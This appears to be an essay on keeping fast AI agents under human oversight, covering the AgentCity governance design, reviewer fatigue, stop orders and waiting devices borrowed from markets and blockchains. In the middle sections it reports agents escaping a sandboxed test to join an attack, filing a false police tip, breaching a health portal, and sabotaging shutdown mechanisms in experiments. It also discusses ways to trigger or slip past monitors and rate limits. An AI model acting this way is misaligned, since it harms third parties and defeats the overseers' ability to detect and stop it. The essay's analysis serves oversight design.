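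In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) worries that AI could give one person control of the whole executive branch. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the US president should control every executive decision. In practice, nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom can delay or quietly resist. But a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could review every memo and apply the president's likely preferences to questions the president has never considered. Rozenshtein argues that this would remove delay and resistance that may help prevent tyranny.

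Rules written in advance can also authorise an action that nobody with political responsibility has considered. In a scenario from the same lecture, a foreign system probes the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. A military AI system, acting on authority delegated beforehand, disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes. An officer is told at 3:51, and the president finds out at breakfast. The system has followed its rules, but the president has had no chance to decide whether to strike back on this occasion.

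### Designing refusal in

Designers can build in refusal, so Livermore need not be right that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". The legal interlock denies a forbidden act even if the agent's owner wants it. Blycha and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI", agents that would refuse to break the law for the people they serve. With law-following agents, the interlock would have fewer acts to deny, but it would still catch some of the agents' mistakes. Rozenshtein also mentions law-following AI as a possible remedy, but notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

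Software that refuses unlawful orders protects against the president only if the president cannot switch the refusals off. Whoever controls the software can delete its refusals before giving an order, whereas an official can still refuse on the spot. Another branch of government therefore has to control the rules, and changing them has to be harder than issuing a command. Blycha and colleagues propose something similar for the armed forces, where certain attacks would need approval from separate interlocks run by a commander and a legal officer.

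Human resistance also benefits from variety. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 92%. If 50 copies of one model replace them and all make the same decision, the chance stays at 5%. The 92% figure is too high for real officials, whose decisions are not independent because they share rumours, loyalties and a fear of losing their jobs. A well-designed model might also refuse unlawful orders far more often than 5% of the time, though its copies would share any blind spot.

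Designed refusal is most convincing for acts that a law or contract already forbids. Livermore also worries about lawful orders that are unwise or cruel, which officials can resist by persuading colleagues or asking for reasons. An agent could also object, but someone with the power to change the order would have to listen and have time to reconsider.

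## People as the slowest branch

An objection helps only if somebody has time to consider it, and people may not. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that human slowness may nullify people's control over their machines. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Wiener's argument depends only on machines being faster than people. A machine can finish a task before people understand what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. Their criticism may then come long after it could have changed anything. Wiener compares them to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before the car can stop.

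The power to stop a machine is also useless to someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner can react quickly enough to switch off a factory, but the information arrives too late.

Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. That remedy is demanding. Drivers have an easier one, which is to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

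### AgentCity's three speeds

In AgentCity, which Ruan and Zhang published in April 2026, agents make the rules, software carries them out, and people, the slowest branch, have final authority. It is designed for agents with different owners that work together on the open internet, where no single firm can give orders to all of them. A registry links each agent to a human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent misbehaves.

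An agent that wants a job done proposes a way to divide it into tasks and needs at least five sponsors. The agents discuss the proposal for up to three rounds and then vote, with a quorum of 60%. By default, they have ten minutes to make proposals and fifteen to bid for the tasks, and a supervising agent has five more to review the bids. In that half hour, each agent could take more than 600 steps.

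Software then tests the approved plan against four criteria:

1. The budget stays within its limits.
2. The tasks are within the agents' capabilities.
3. The plan respects the separation between the branches.
4. The tasks depend on one another in a consistent order.

Ruan and Zhang argue that this makes unconstitutional legislation impossible, but it prevents only breaches that the four criteria cover. A hidden instruction in the program that carries out the plan could still get through, because later automatic checks examine the program's structure without working out what each part does. For high-risk jobs, people must review the program, but Ruan and Zhang estimate that reviewers would find such an instruction only 30% to 50% of the time.

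Once work begins, a module called the Guardian can freeze an agent without anyone's approval. It does so if the agent uses tools more than 40 times in one task, sends more than 120 messages, or produces output too unlike its recent work. Two models each measure how far the output lies from the average of the agent's last 20 tasks. If both put it more than two standard deviations away, the agent stops at once, and the blockchain records the freeze afterwards. The software also saves the agent's context and tool calls for people to inspect.

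This test may miss an agent that has behaved badly from the start, because its bad behaviour sets the average. It may also stop too many good agents. If the distances follow a normal distribution, each model will flag about 2.3% of ordinary outputs. Suppose the firm registered its buyer as one agent, with each order counting as a task. At 36,000 orders an hour, one model would raise a false alarm every four or five seconds. Three freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole job, so all purchasing would stop after about 13 seconds. Requiring both models to agree would help, but it would help less if they often make the same mistake.

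An attacker could also set off freezes to halt a job. Ruan and Zhang make this harder for agents with good reputations, which can have up to six freezes before the job stops. They also double the counting period after each emergency stop, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. The longer period seems to work against their aim, since three freezes are easier to reach in 40 minutes than in 20.

### While the panel deliberates

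Only people can restart a frozen agent. The default panel has seven members, and the software rejects any setting below five. Each member puts down a deposit, which the others can take away by a two-thirds majority. Members may not rule on jobs that involve their own agents. They can freeze agents, end jobs, penalise owners and change limits such as the cap of 40 tool uses, but they cannot propose or carry out work. One member can lift a freeze alone, but nobody may do so more than twice in a row on the same job. Lifting an emergency stop takes at least two signatures.

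A frozen task stays frozen until the panel decides. The panel can dismiss the alarm, clarify the task and let the agent resume, give the task to another agent, or end the job. Tasks that depend on the frozen one have to wait too, while unrelated tasks can continue.

Some results also need a person's approval before the next task can start. If the reviewers don't respond in time, backup reviewers take over. If they don't respond either, the task fails and the next one can't start.

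| Branch | Step | Default time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Freezing a suspect agent | At once |
| Software | Recording a finished task on the blockchain | Usually 0.25 to 2.2 seconds |
| Agents | Making proposals, bidding and reviewing bids | Up to 30 minutes |
| People | Judging a result | 5 minutes to 1 hour, then backup reviewers |

Ruan and Zhang save the human panel's time by sending it only what software cannot settle. Code checks results that can be proved correct, such as a sorted list. For results such as the topic of a web page, several agents do the same task and the software checks whether enough of them agree, for example two out of three. The panel judges strategy papers, public statements and legal drafts. If two agents give the same wrong answer, the panel may never see it.

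The April version registers an experiment with 200 agents but reports no results. One of its hypotheses is that the panel will act within two rounds of legislation after the software detects agents voting as a bloc. A program with fixed decision rules will play the panel, so the experiment can test the procedure but not how quickly or well people would judge.

### Approving almost everything

People who use coding agents already review many actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving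 each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

Approving 93% of requests doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99% of the firm's orders are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. AgentCity's software would mark that reviewer as suspect, because it flags any panel member who approves more than 95% of cases or more than 20 in a row.

Ruan and Zhang expect honest reviewers to approve 70% to 85% of cases. Assuming 85%, they put the chance of a false alarm at 3.9% per reviewer in 30 days. That is roughly the chance that 20 particular decisions are all approvals, but a busy reviewer has many chances to produce such a run. If decisions are independent, someone who approves 85% of cases will reach 21 approvals in a row about once every 196 decisions, which is about ten hours' work at 20 decisions an hour. At the 93% approval rate for the coding agent,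 it would happen about once every 51 decisions. The firm could learn more by slipping known bad orders into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Reviewers are likely to miss more bad orders when bad orders are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading purchase orders is a different task, but it has the same difficulty because almost every order is harmless.

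Time pressure makes it harder to disagree with a machine. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to consider an AI system's suggestion. With more time, people were better able to depart from a wrong suggestion. A second experiment gave people an explanation and extra time for cases where the system had low confidence. This improved their performance on the low-confidence cases that the system got wrong. A firm with few reviewers could similarly have them spend most of their time on the orders where its software has the lowest confidence.

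Professionals also fail to stop things when the rules tell them to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report on unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway outside safe limits. Pilots are supposed to break off and try again, but they do so only about 3% of the time. People can fail to act even when they have plenty of time. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use it. When the same escalator trapped someone in July, it stopped within about two minutes. This suggests that reviewers need practice in stopping things as well as the power to do so, though one case cannot prove that the campaign worked.

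### How long it takes to notice

Like Wiener's factory owner, a reviewer may not know that there is anything to stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI needed to know the source to stop the agents from attacking somebody else.

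News of two other cases from that summer took months to reach the people affected. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

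Detection ends when the company learns what its agent did, and disclosure ends when the people affected learn of it. The two months in Philadelphia include both stages, so they don't show which took longer. The Australian dates give the total time to disclosure, but only an upper limit on the time to detection.

A company that detects an action late needs better records and monitoring, while one that discloses it late needs a deadline for telling the people affected. Faster reviewers would not have helped in either case unless someone had shown them the action. An agent that takes a step every 2.7 seconds could take about 1.9 million steps in two months.

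### What makes an order to stop effective

Even after someone notices a problem, an order to stop an agent does nothing by itself. Perez sets out four things that it depends on:

- **Technical means.** There has to be a way to stop the agent, preferably without causing worse harm.
- **Authority.** Someone needs the right to order the stop.
- **Evidence.** The rules have to settle what evidence is enough to justify it.
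- **Standing.** The rules also have to settle whose knowledge counts.

Often one party notices an AI agent's error, another has the right to stop the agent, and a third can stop it quickly. If a firm's AI buyer starts sending duplicate orders, the supplier may notice first but have no right to stop it. The firm's manager has that right but may be asleep. The cloud company that runs the software could cut it off within seconds but knows nothing about the orders.

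An order can work quickly when one company controls access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could shut off access but could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

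Agents at work are harder to stop because they are spread across several companies' systems. Halting the model may leave in place scheduled tasks and instructions already sent to other software. The agent may also resist. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and in a benchmark with more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

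But a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, so the firm can stop the buyer by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection, whether or not the model follows an order to stop. The firm should also check who is giving the order. In one documented case, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent then shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to the stranger.

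Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. This probably overstates how often stopping fails, because incidents stopped before they do harm are less likely to reach the database. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical means for physical and agentic systems, and legal authority for informational and economic harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

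Existing law does little to fill these gaps. Of the 40 legal and policy instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order its use or on what evidence.

Older safety laws show that the speed of a stop depends heavily on who may order it. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court. Under rules California adopted after a 2012 refinery fire, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. That arrangement suits fast agents better than a court order does, because someone close to the problem can act without asking permission.

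### Reviewing every act or setting limits

The best argument for reviewing every act is that one act can be disastrous, and a reviewer who reads only a sample will probably miss it. A person may also notice a danger that nobody thought to write a rule against, and having a person approve each act leaves someone responsible for each decision.

But that responsibility may be unfair if the person has no real chance to catch the mistake. Perez uses Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without having control. Perez also cites Green's study of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green concluded that these policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

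People can instead set limits in advance, as they do with any rule that software enforces, and then review a sample of what happens within them. Railways use speed limits in a similar way. As Perez points out, no rule can make a train's brakes work faster, but a speed limit can keep the braking time short enough. Limits also leave people fewer decisions to make. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

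Checking samples can reveal a common fault, but it may take a long time. If 1% of orders are bad, a reviewer has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad order. At 20 an hour, that takes 15 hours. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of bad orders, as Wolfe's volunteers did with rare tools, it takes about 21 hours to have the same chance of noticing one.

In 15 hours, the buyer would send 540,000 orders, of which 5,400 would be bad. With a limit of $5,000 per order, the firm could lose up to $27 million. The firm therefore also needs a cap on the total the buyer can spend before someone has looked at the sample.

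For most orders, setting limits and reviewing samples works better than having a person click "approve" thousands of times. Individual approval is still worthwhile for irreversible acts, as long as they are rare enough for the reviewer to consider each one carefully.

Neither approach deals well with an agent that drifts away from its task through small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which an automatic monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they occurred. At 2.7 seconds a step, that is about ten seconds' warning. A person who needs thirty seconds to judge an order could not act in that time, but software could pause the agent until the person decides.

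## Building waiting periods into fast systems

Besides pausing an agent when a monitor raises an alarm, software can make it wait in seven main ways, all tried or proposed for exchanges, blockchains or internet services.

| Device | What waits | When the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| Timelock | An approved change | At a set time |
| Circuit breaker | All activity of one kind, once a measured quantity crosses a threshold | After a set pause |
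| Rate limit | Actions above a quota | When earlier actions drop out of the count |
| Batch processing | Everything that arrives during an interval | When the interval closes |
| Small delay | Each incoming message | After a fixed or random fraction of a second |
| Wait that grows with the stakes | Large or risky actions | Later for larger amounts |
| Wait that grows with objectors | Contested actions | Later when more people object |

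### Timelocks and rate limits

Suppose the firm's rule-maker wants to raise the spending limit from $5,000 to $8,000 per order. With a 24-hour timelock, software stores the exact wording of the new rule and the earliest time it may take effect. The software blocks any attempt to apply the rule before then, and a manager can read it and cancel it during the wait. Blockchain projects do much the same. The lending service Compound, for example, makes approved changes wait at least two days.

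Timelocks suit rules, which change rarely. If the firm put a 24-hour timelock on every order, 864,000 orders would be waiting at any moment.

A rate limit lets some actions through immediately and holds back the rest. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a common version, the sliding window, in which software records the time of each request and counts those made in the last minute. When the count reaches the limit, new requests wait until the oldest counted request is more than a minute old. Under a limit of 100 orders a minute, the firm's buyer would reach the limit in ten seconds and then wait fifty. Its maximum spending would fall from $3 million to $500,000 a minute.

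A count that resets at the start of each minute is weaker, because the buyer could send 100 orders in the last ten seconds of one minute and another 100 in the first ten seconds of the next.

Companies that sell access to AI models already impose rate limits. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in Tier 1 and 4,000 in Tier 4. At four steps per order, the buyer makes 2,400 requests a minute. The Tier 1 limit would hold it to about 12 orders a minute, and the Tier 4 limit would not slow it. But a script can send many orders after a single request, so the firm has to count outgoing orders to limit purchasing.

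A limit can also adjust itself. *HiveMind* borrows a method for avoiding internet congestion. It raises the number of simultaneous requests in small steps while the service responds quickly, and halves the number when the service slows. The firm could similarly cut the buyer from ten orders a second to five whenever the reviewer's queue grew too long, then gradually restore its speed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

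Circuit breakers have a longer record in financial markets, where their best-known test was on 6 May 2010. US share prices, already down that day, fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated. According to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they published preliminary findings after 12 days and final ones after almost five months.

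MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the final report on the crash. The summary describes what happened to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large fund starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
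| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange CME pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. When the fund had earlier used a mixture of manual and automatic trading, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

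CME's circuit breaker, called stop logic, is designed for stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. It pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At the May 6 low of 1,056, six points was about 0.6%. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange doesn't match them.

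The pause came when offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, so even a modest sale could push the price down a long way. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to reconsider anything but long enough for trading programs to recalculate and new offers to accumulate.

The final report presents the pause as evidence that stopping a market can work. CFTC commissioner Chilton had already called for "deep breath mechanisms" in fast markets in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. The timing fits, but one episode cannot show that the pause caused the recovery. Stop logic acts when the price is falling unusually fast, and a fall that steep may be about to slow anyway. Low prices also attract buyers. The fund kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so buyers had clearly returned,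 but they might have returned without a pause. There was no second E-mini market that fell equally far and stayed open for comparison.

CME Group (2010) said that its stop logic and other controls "operated as designed". This means that the software did what CME had programmed it to do, not that it ended the crash. Stop logic had paused the E-mini several times before, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. A better test would compare many such pauses with similar falls that stopped just short of the trigger.

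### When only part of a market pauses

A second crisis hit individual shares while the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had automatic pauses set at their own thresholds, and the sudden fall triggered many of them. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only a few shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but when many stopped at once, some shares had no serious buyers left.

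Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers to buy, which nobody had expected to be used. Offers to buy shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) may have made this worse by slowing down when other exchanges did not. When a share's price moved too far, the NYSE briefly stopped automatic trading in it so that more buyers could arrive. Euromoney's *FX comment* treats it as almost obvious that this worsened the fall, because US shares no longer traded on just one exchange. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?*, also argue that circuit breakers going off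 at different times may have driven buyers away. On this view, sell orders that would have waited on the NYSE went to exchanges with fewer buyers.

Others told the regulators that the slowdown had helped by giving the NYSE time to gather buyers, who absorbed some of the selling. The times Lee and colleagues give for three shares support neither side fully. Accenture and Procter & Gamble reached their lowest prices more than a minute after the NYSE slowed trading in them. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, so the slowdown cannot have caused that fall.

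The preliminary findings also show that about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Almost all of these had their main listing on a separate exchange, NYSE Arca. The NYSE's slowdown therefore cannot directly explain most of the worst falls, though it may have deepened some of them.

Regulators responded by requiring every US exchange to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with "limit up-limit down", which blocks only trades outside a moving price band.

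An agent could exploit a pause that applies in some places but not others much faster than a person could. If one online marketplace stopped the firm's buying agent after a price spike, the agent could send the same order to another marketplace in its next step, about three seconds later. To prevent this, the firm's own circuit breaker would have to cover both marketplaces.

### China's circuit breaker

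China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% early in the afternoon and trading paused. When it resumed, the loss reached 7% in about six minutes, and the market closed. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within the first 15 minutes, and the loss reached 7% less than two minutes after the pause. Trading that day lasted about 15 minutes in total. The authorities suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

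One explanation is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a trading halt pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Somebody who may want to sell later in the day has a reason to sell before trading halts, and each such sale brings the halt nearer. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) describes how a circuit breaker can make traders place their orders earlier. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it.

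The Chinese case doesn't isolate this effect, because investors also had bad news that week, including a weaker currency, and expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to expire. But the design made a rush to sell more likely, because after the pause the index was only two percentage points away from a closure that would stop trading until the next day. The US breakers are set at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market didn't go on to fall 13% on any of them.

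A daily spending limit could create a magnet effect at the firm by pulling orders forward. Suppose several departments share the buyer, and purchasing stops each day once the total reaches $1 million. When the total reaches $900,000, every department has a reason to submit tomorrow's orders now. If the firm gradually slowed all orders from $500,000 onwards, departments would gain less by ordering just before the cut-off. The firm could also give each department its own allowance.

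### Batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions to stop traders from racing one another. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so when news changes what a share is worth, the first trader to react can trade at the old price. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange would instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price that balances supply and demand. Traders whose orders arrived within the same tenth of a second would compete on price instead of speed.

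Speed would still matter occasionally. If one trader is faster than another by δ and each batch lasts τ, the faster one gains an advantage only when news arrives so late in the interval that the slower one misses the batch. If the news is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of this is

δ/τ

A lead of 100 microseconds could matter every time in continuous trading, but it would matter only once in a thousand times if orders were batched every tenth of a second.

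Budish and colleagues studied the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The prices should move together, but one briefly lags behind the other, and a fast trader can profit from the gap. Faster trading shortened the median gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap hardly changed. They estimated the total profit available from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

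Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured such races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Using messages from the London Stock Exchange, including those from traders who lost, they found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about a fifth of trading volume. They also estimated that eliminating races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. This estimate was untested because no major share market had switched from continuous trading to trading in batches.

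The firm's buyer isn't racing anyone, but batches would let a checker compare orders with one another. If orders left the firm once a minute, software could check each batch of 600 for duplicates, or for a large purchase split into small ones, which a reviewer who saw each order alone might miss.

### Small delays

Some exchanges use a delay too short for a person to notice. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled cable. It receives other exchanges' prices without this delay, so it can update orders whose prices follow the wider market before a faster trader can trade against them at an outdated price. Delaying every message equally would achieve little, because the messages would arrive in the same order as before.

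In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) studied IEX's change from a private trading venue to a full exchange. Shares moved over in stages, so Hu could compare those that had moved with those that had not. Overall market quality improved, despite fears that a delayed exchange would disrupt it. But IEX's legal status changed at the same time, and other brokers now had to take its prices into account, so the delay may not have caused the improvement.

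The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015. It applied to orders that would trade immediately, but not to some of the orders waiting to trade. Someone with a waiting order could see a trade on another exchange and cancel before the delayed order arrived. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this protected those traders on Alpha but raised trading costs across the wider market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that market-wide costs had changed. Both studies had to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of a change in Alpha's fees, which makes their results less certain.

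Traders can shorten a random delay by sending several copies of an order. If each copy's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3 milliseconds, a single copy is delayed 2 milliseconds on average, and the fastest of nine is delayed 1.2 on average. To prevent this, the exchange would have to detect copies or give all of one trader's orders the same delay.

None of these delays is long enough for the firm's AI reviewer, which needs two seconds per order. A three-second delay would give it time to review an order and send an objection, as long as no other orders were waiting.

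### Waits that grow with the stakes

A fixed wait is often too long for small actions and too short for large ones. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes holding periods on blockchains that lengthen with the total value of the tokens involved. Someone who acquires a large amount must hold it longer before voting with it or moving it elsewhere.

The firm could let orders under $5,000 go out immediately, hold those up to $50,000 for an hour and larger ones for a day. But the buyer could then avoid the wait by splitting a $100,000 purchase into 21 orders of about $4,760. An agent might do this without intending to evade the rule, if it is trying to get parts quickly and finds that small orders arrive sooner.

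The firm can fix this by basing the wait on a running total. If it adds up everything the buyer has ordered from a supplier in the past day, the eleventh small order takes the total past $50,000 and has to wait. The total should include orders from all copies of the buyer and orders to all companies with the same owner, since a supplier can register under several names. Single orders are a poor measure of danger. The sale that started the flash crash was dangerous because of its total size, $4.1 billion, which the fund's program had divided into many smaller orders.

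### Waits that grow with the number of objectors

Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, delays a decision longer when more of the people affected oppose it. Lido pools its customers' ether, Ethereum's currency, and stakes it, which means locking it up to help run the network in return for rewards. Customers receive a token called stETH in exchange. Holders of another token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules, so they could harm customers who have no vote.

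Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* and Lido's *Governance Stack* describe how customers can slow a decision or leave:

1. An approved proposal waits at least three days. If there are no objections, the software schedules it, and it can run 24 hours later.
2. Customers who object lock their stETH in a special account. Once they have locked more than 1% of all stETH, no decision can run for 5 to 45 days.
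3. If more than 10% is locked, the objectors can force a "rage quit". Decisions then stay blocked until those objectors have withdrawn from Lido.
4. If there is no rage quit, a "cooldown" follows, during which pending decisions can run even if opposition is still above 1%.

*Dual Governance*, a note on the settings, gives the same limits. The wait grows in proportion to the opposition. If R is the percentage of stETH that objectors have locked, between 1 and 10, a straight line between the limits gives

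wait in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9

Opposition of 4% would therefore block decisions for about 18 days.

*LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the proposal for the system, rejects an ordinary timelock because withdrawing staked ether can take longer when many people want to leave, so a fixed wait might end while some are still in the queue. A rage quit instead lasts until they have withdrawn.

Counting tokens instead of people makes opposition harder to fake. An agent could open a thousand accounts in seconds, but it would still have to obtain 1% of all stETH. Objectors must also lock their tokens for at least five hours, so they can't use a loan that must be repaid within a single transaction. If they go as far as a rage quit, their ether stays locked for a further 60 to 180 days.

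Small customers may struggle to object in time. Runtime Verification, which reviewed the design, put the money at stake at $33 billion, so 1% is $330 million. Many small holders would have to find one another within a few days to reach that amount, while one very large holder could block decisions alone. The reviewers also proved a limit on how long objectors can delay decisions without a rage quit, assuming somebody activates each change of state as soon as the rules allow.

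If the firm let its departments object to a change in the approved suppliers, it could weight each objection by how much the department buys. An objection from one department might add a day to the waiting period, and objections from departments responsible for half the firm's purchases might add a week. If the firm counted the departments' agents instead, each department would have a reason to create more of them.

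### Binding every route

A waiting period protects only against the actions it applies to. Wango and colleagues describe the theft of about $70 million from UPCX, a blockchain payments project, in April 2025. UPCX delayed ordinary withdrawals and governance proposals by one to seven days, but did not delay administrators' actions. An attacker who gained control of an administrator's account replaced part of the software with a version that skipped the withdrawal delay, then moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

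Changes to a waiting period therefore need a waiting period too. If the firm's buyer had to wait a day before placing a large order but could edit the software that counted the hours, it could remove the wait and order immediately. After the theft, UPCX planned to require five of nine keyholders to approve administrative actions.

The clock also needs protection. An agent that controls the computer's clock could move it forward, and one that writes the records could backdate an order's announcement. UPCX decided to measure its delays in blocks instead of recorded times, which the computer assembling a block may be able to adjust. The firm could have a separate service record when the reviewer receives each order and start the wait then. If the wait started only when the reviewer confirmed receipt, the reviewer could block an order by never confirming receipt.

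Announcing a restriction in advance can cause a rush too. If the rule-maker gives a day's notice of a lower spending limit, the buyer has a day to place large orders under the old one. Blycha and colleagues propose that reductions in authority take effect at once and only increases be delayed, which avoids this problem.

Finally, a delay helps only if a person or system uses the time. In the attack on Beanstalk, reviewers had 24 hours but could not read the code that would run. The firm can assign work to each of its waits, as in the following example, which uses illustrative settings.

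| Device | Setting for the firm | What happens during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Timelock | 24 hours before a new supplier joins the approved list | The bank confirms the supplier's account and a manager reads the change |
| Circuit breaker | 15 minutes without purchases of an item whose price has risen 20% in an hour, on any marketplace | Software compares other suppliers' prices |
| Rate limit | 100 orders in any 60 seconds | Four AI reviewers check every order |
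| Batch processing | Orders leave once a minute | Software looks for duplicates and split orders |
| Small delay | Three seconds before an urgent order leaves | An AI reviewer judges it |
| Wait that grows with the stakes | One hour after the day's total with a supplier passes $50,000 | A person reads the recent orders |
| Wait that grows with objectors | One to seven days, by share of purchases | Departments explain their objections and the rule-maker revises the change |

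The firm wouldn't need all seven. For example, the batch and the rate limit overlap, and an order that waits a minute for its batch doesn't need a separate three-second delay.

### Proposals for agent economies

Several recent proposals would apply these devices to whole markets of AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which consumers' agents, shopping for energy or insurance, make the market unstable even though each agent acts sensibly. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same.

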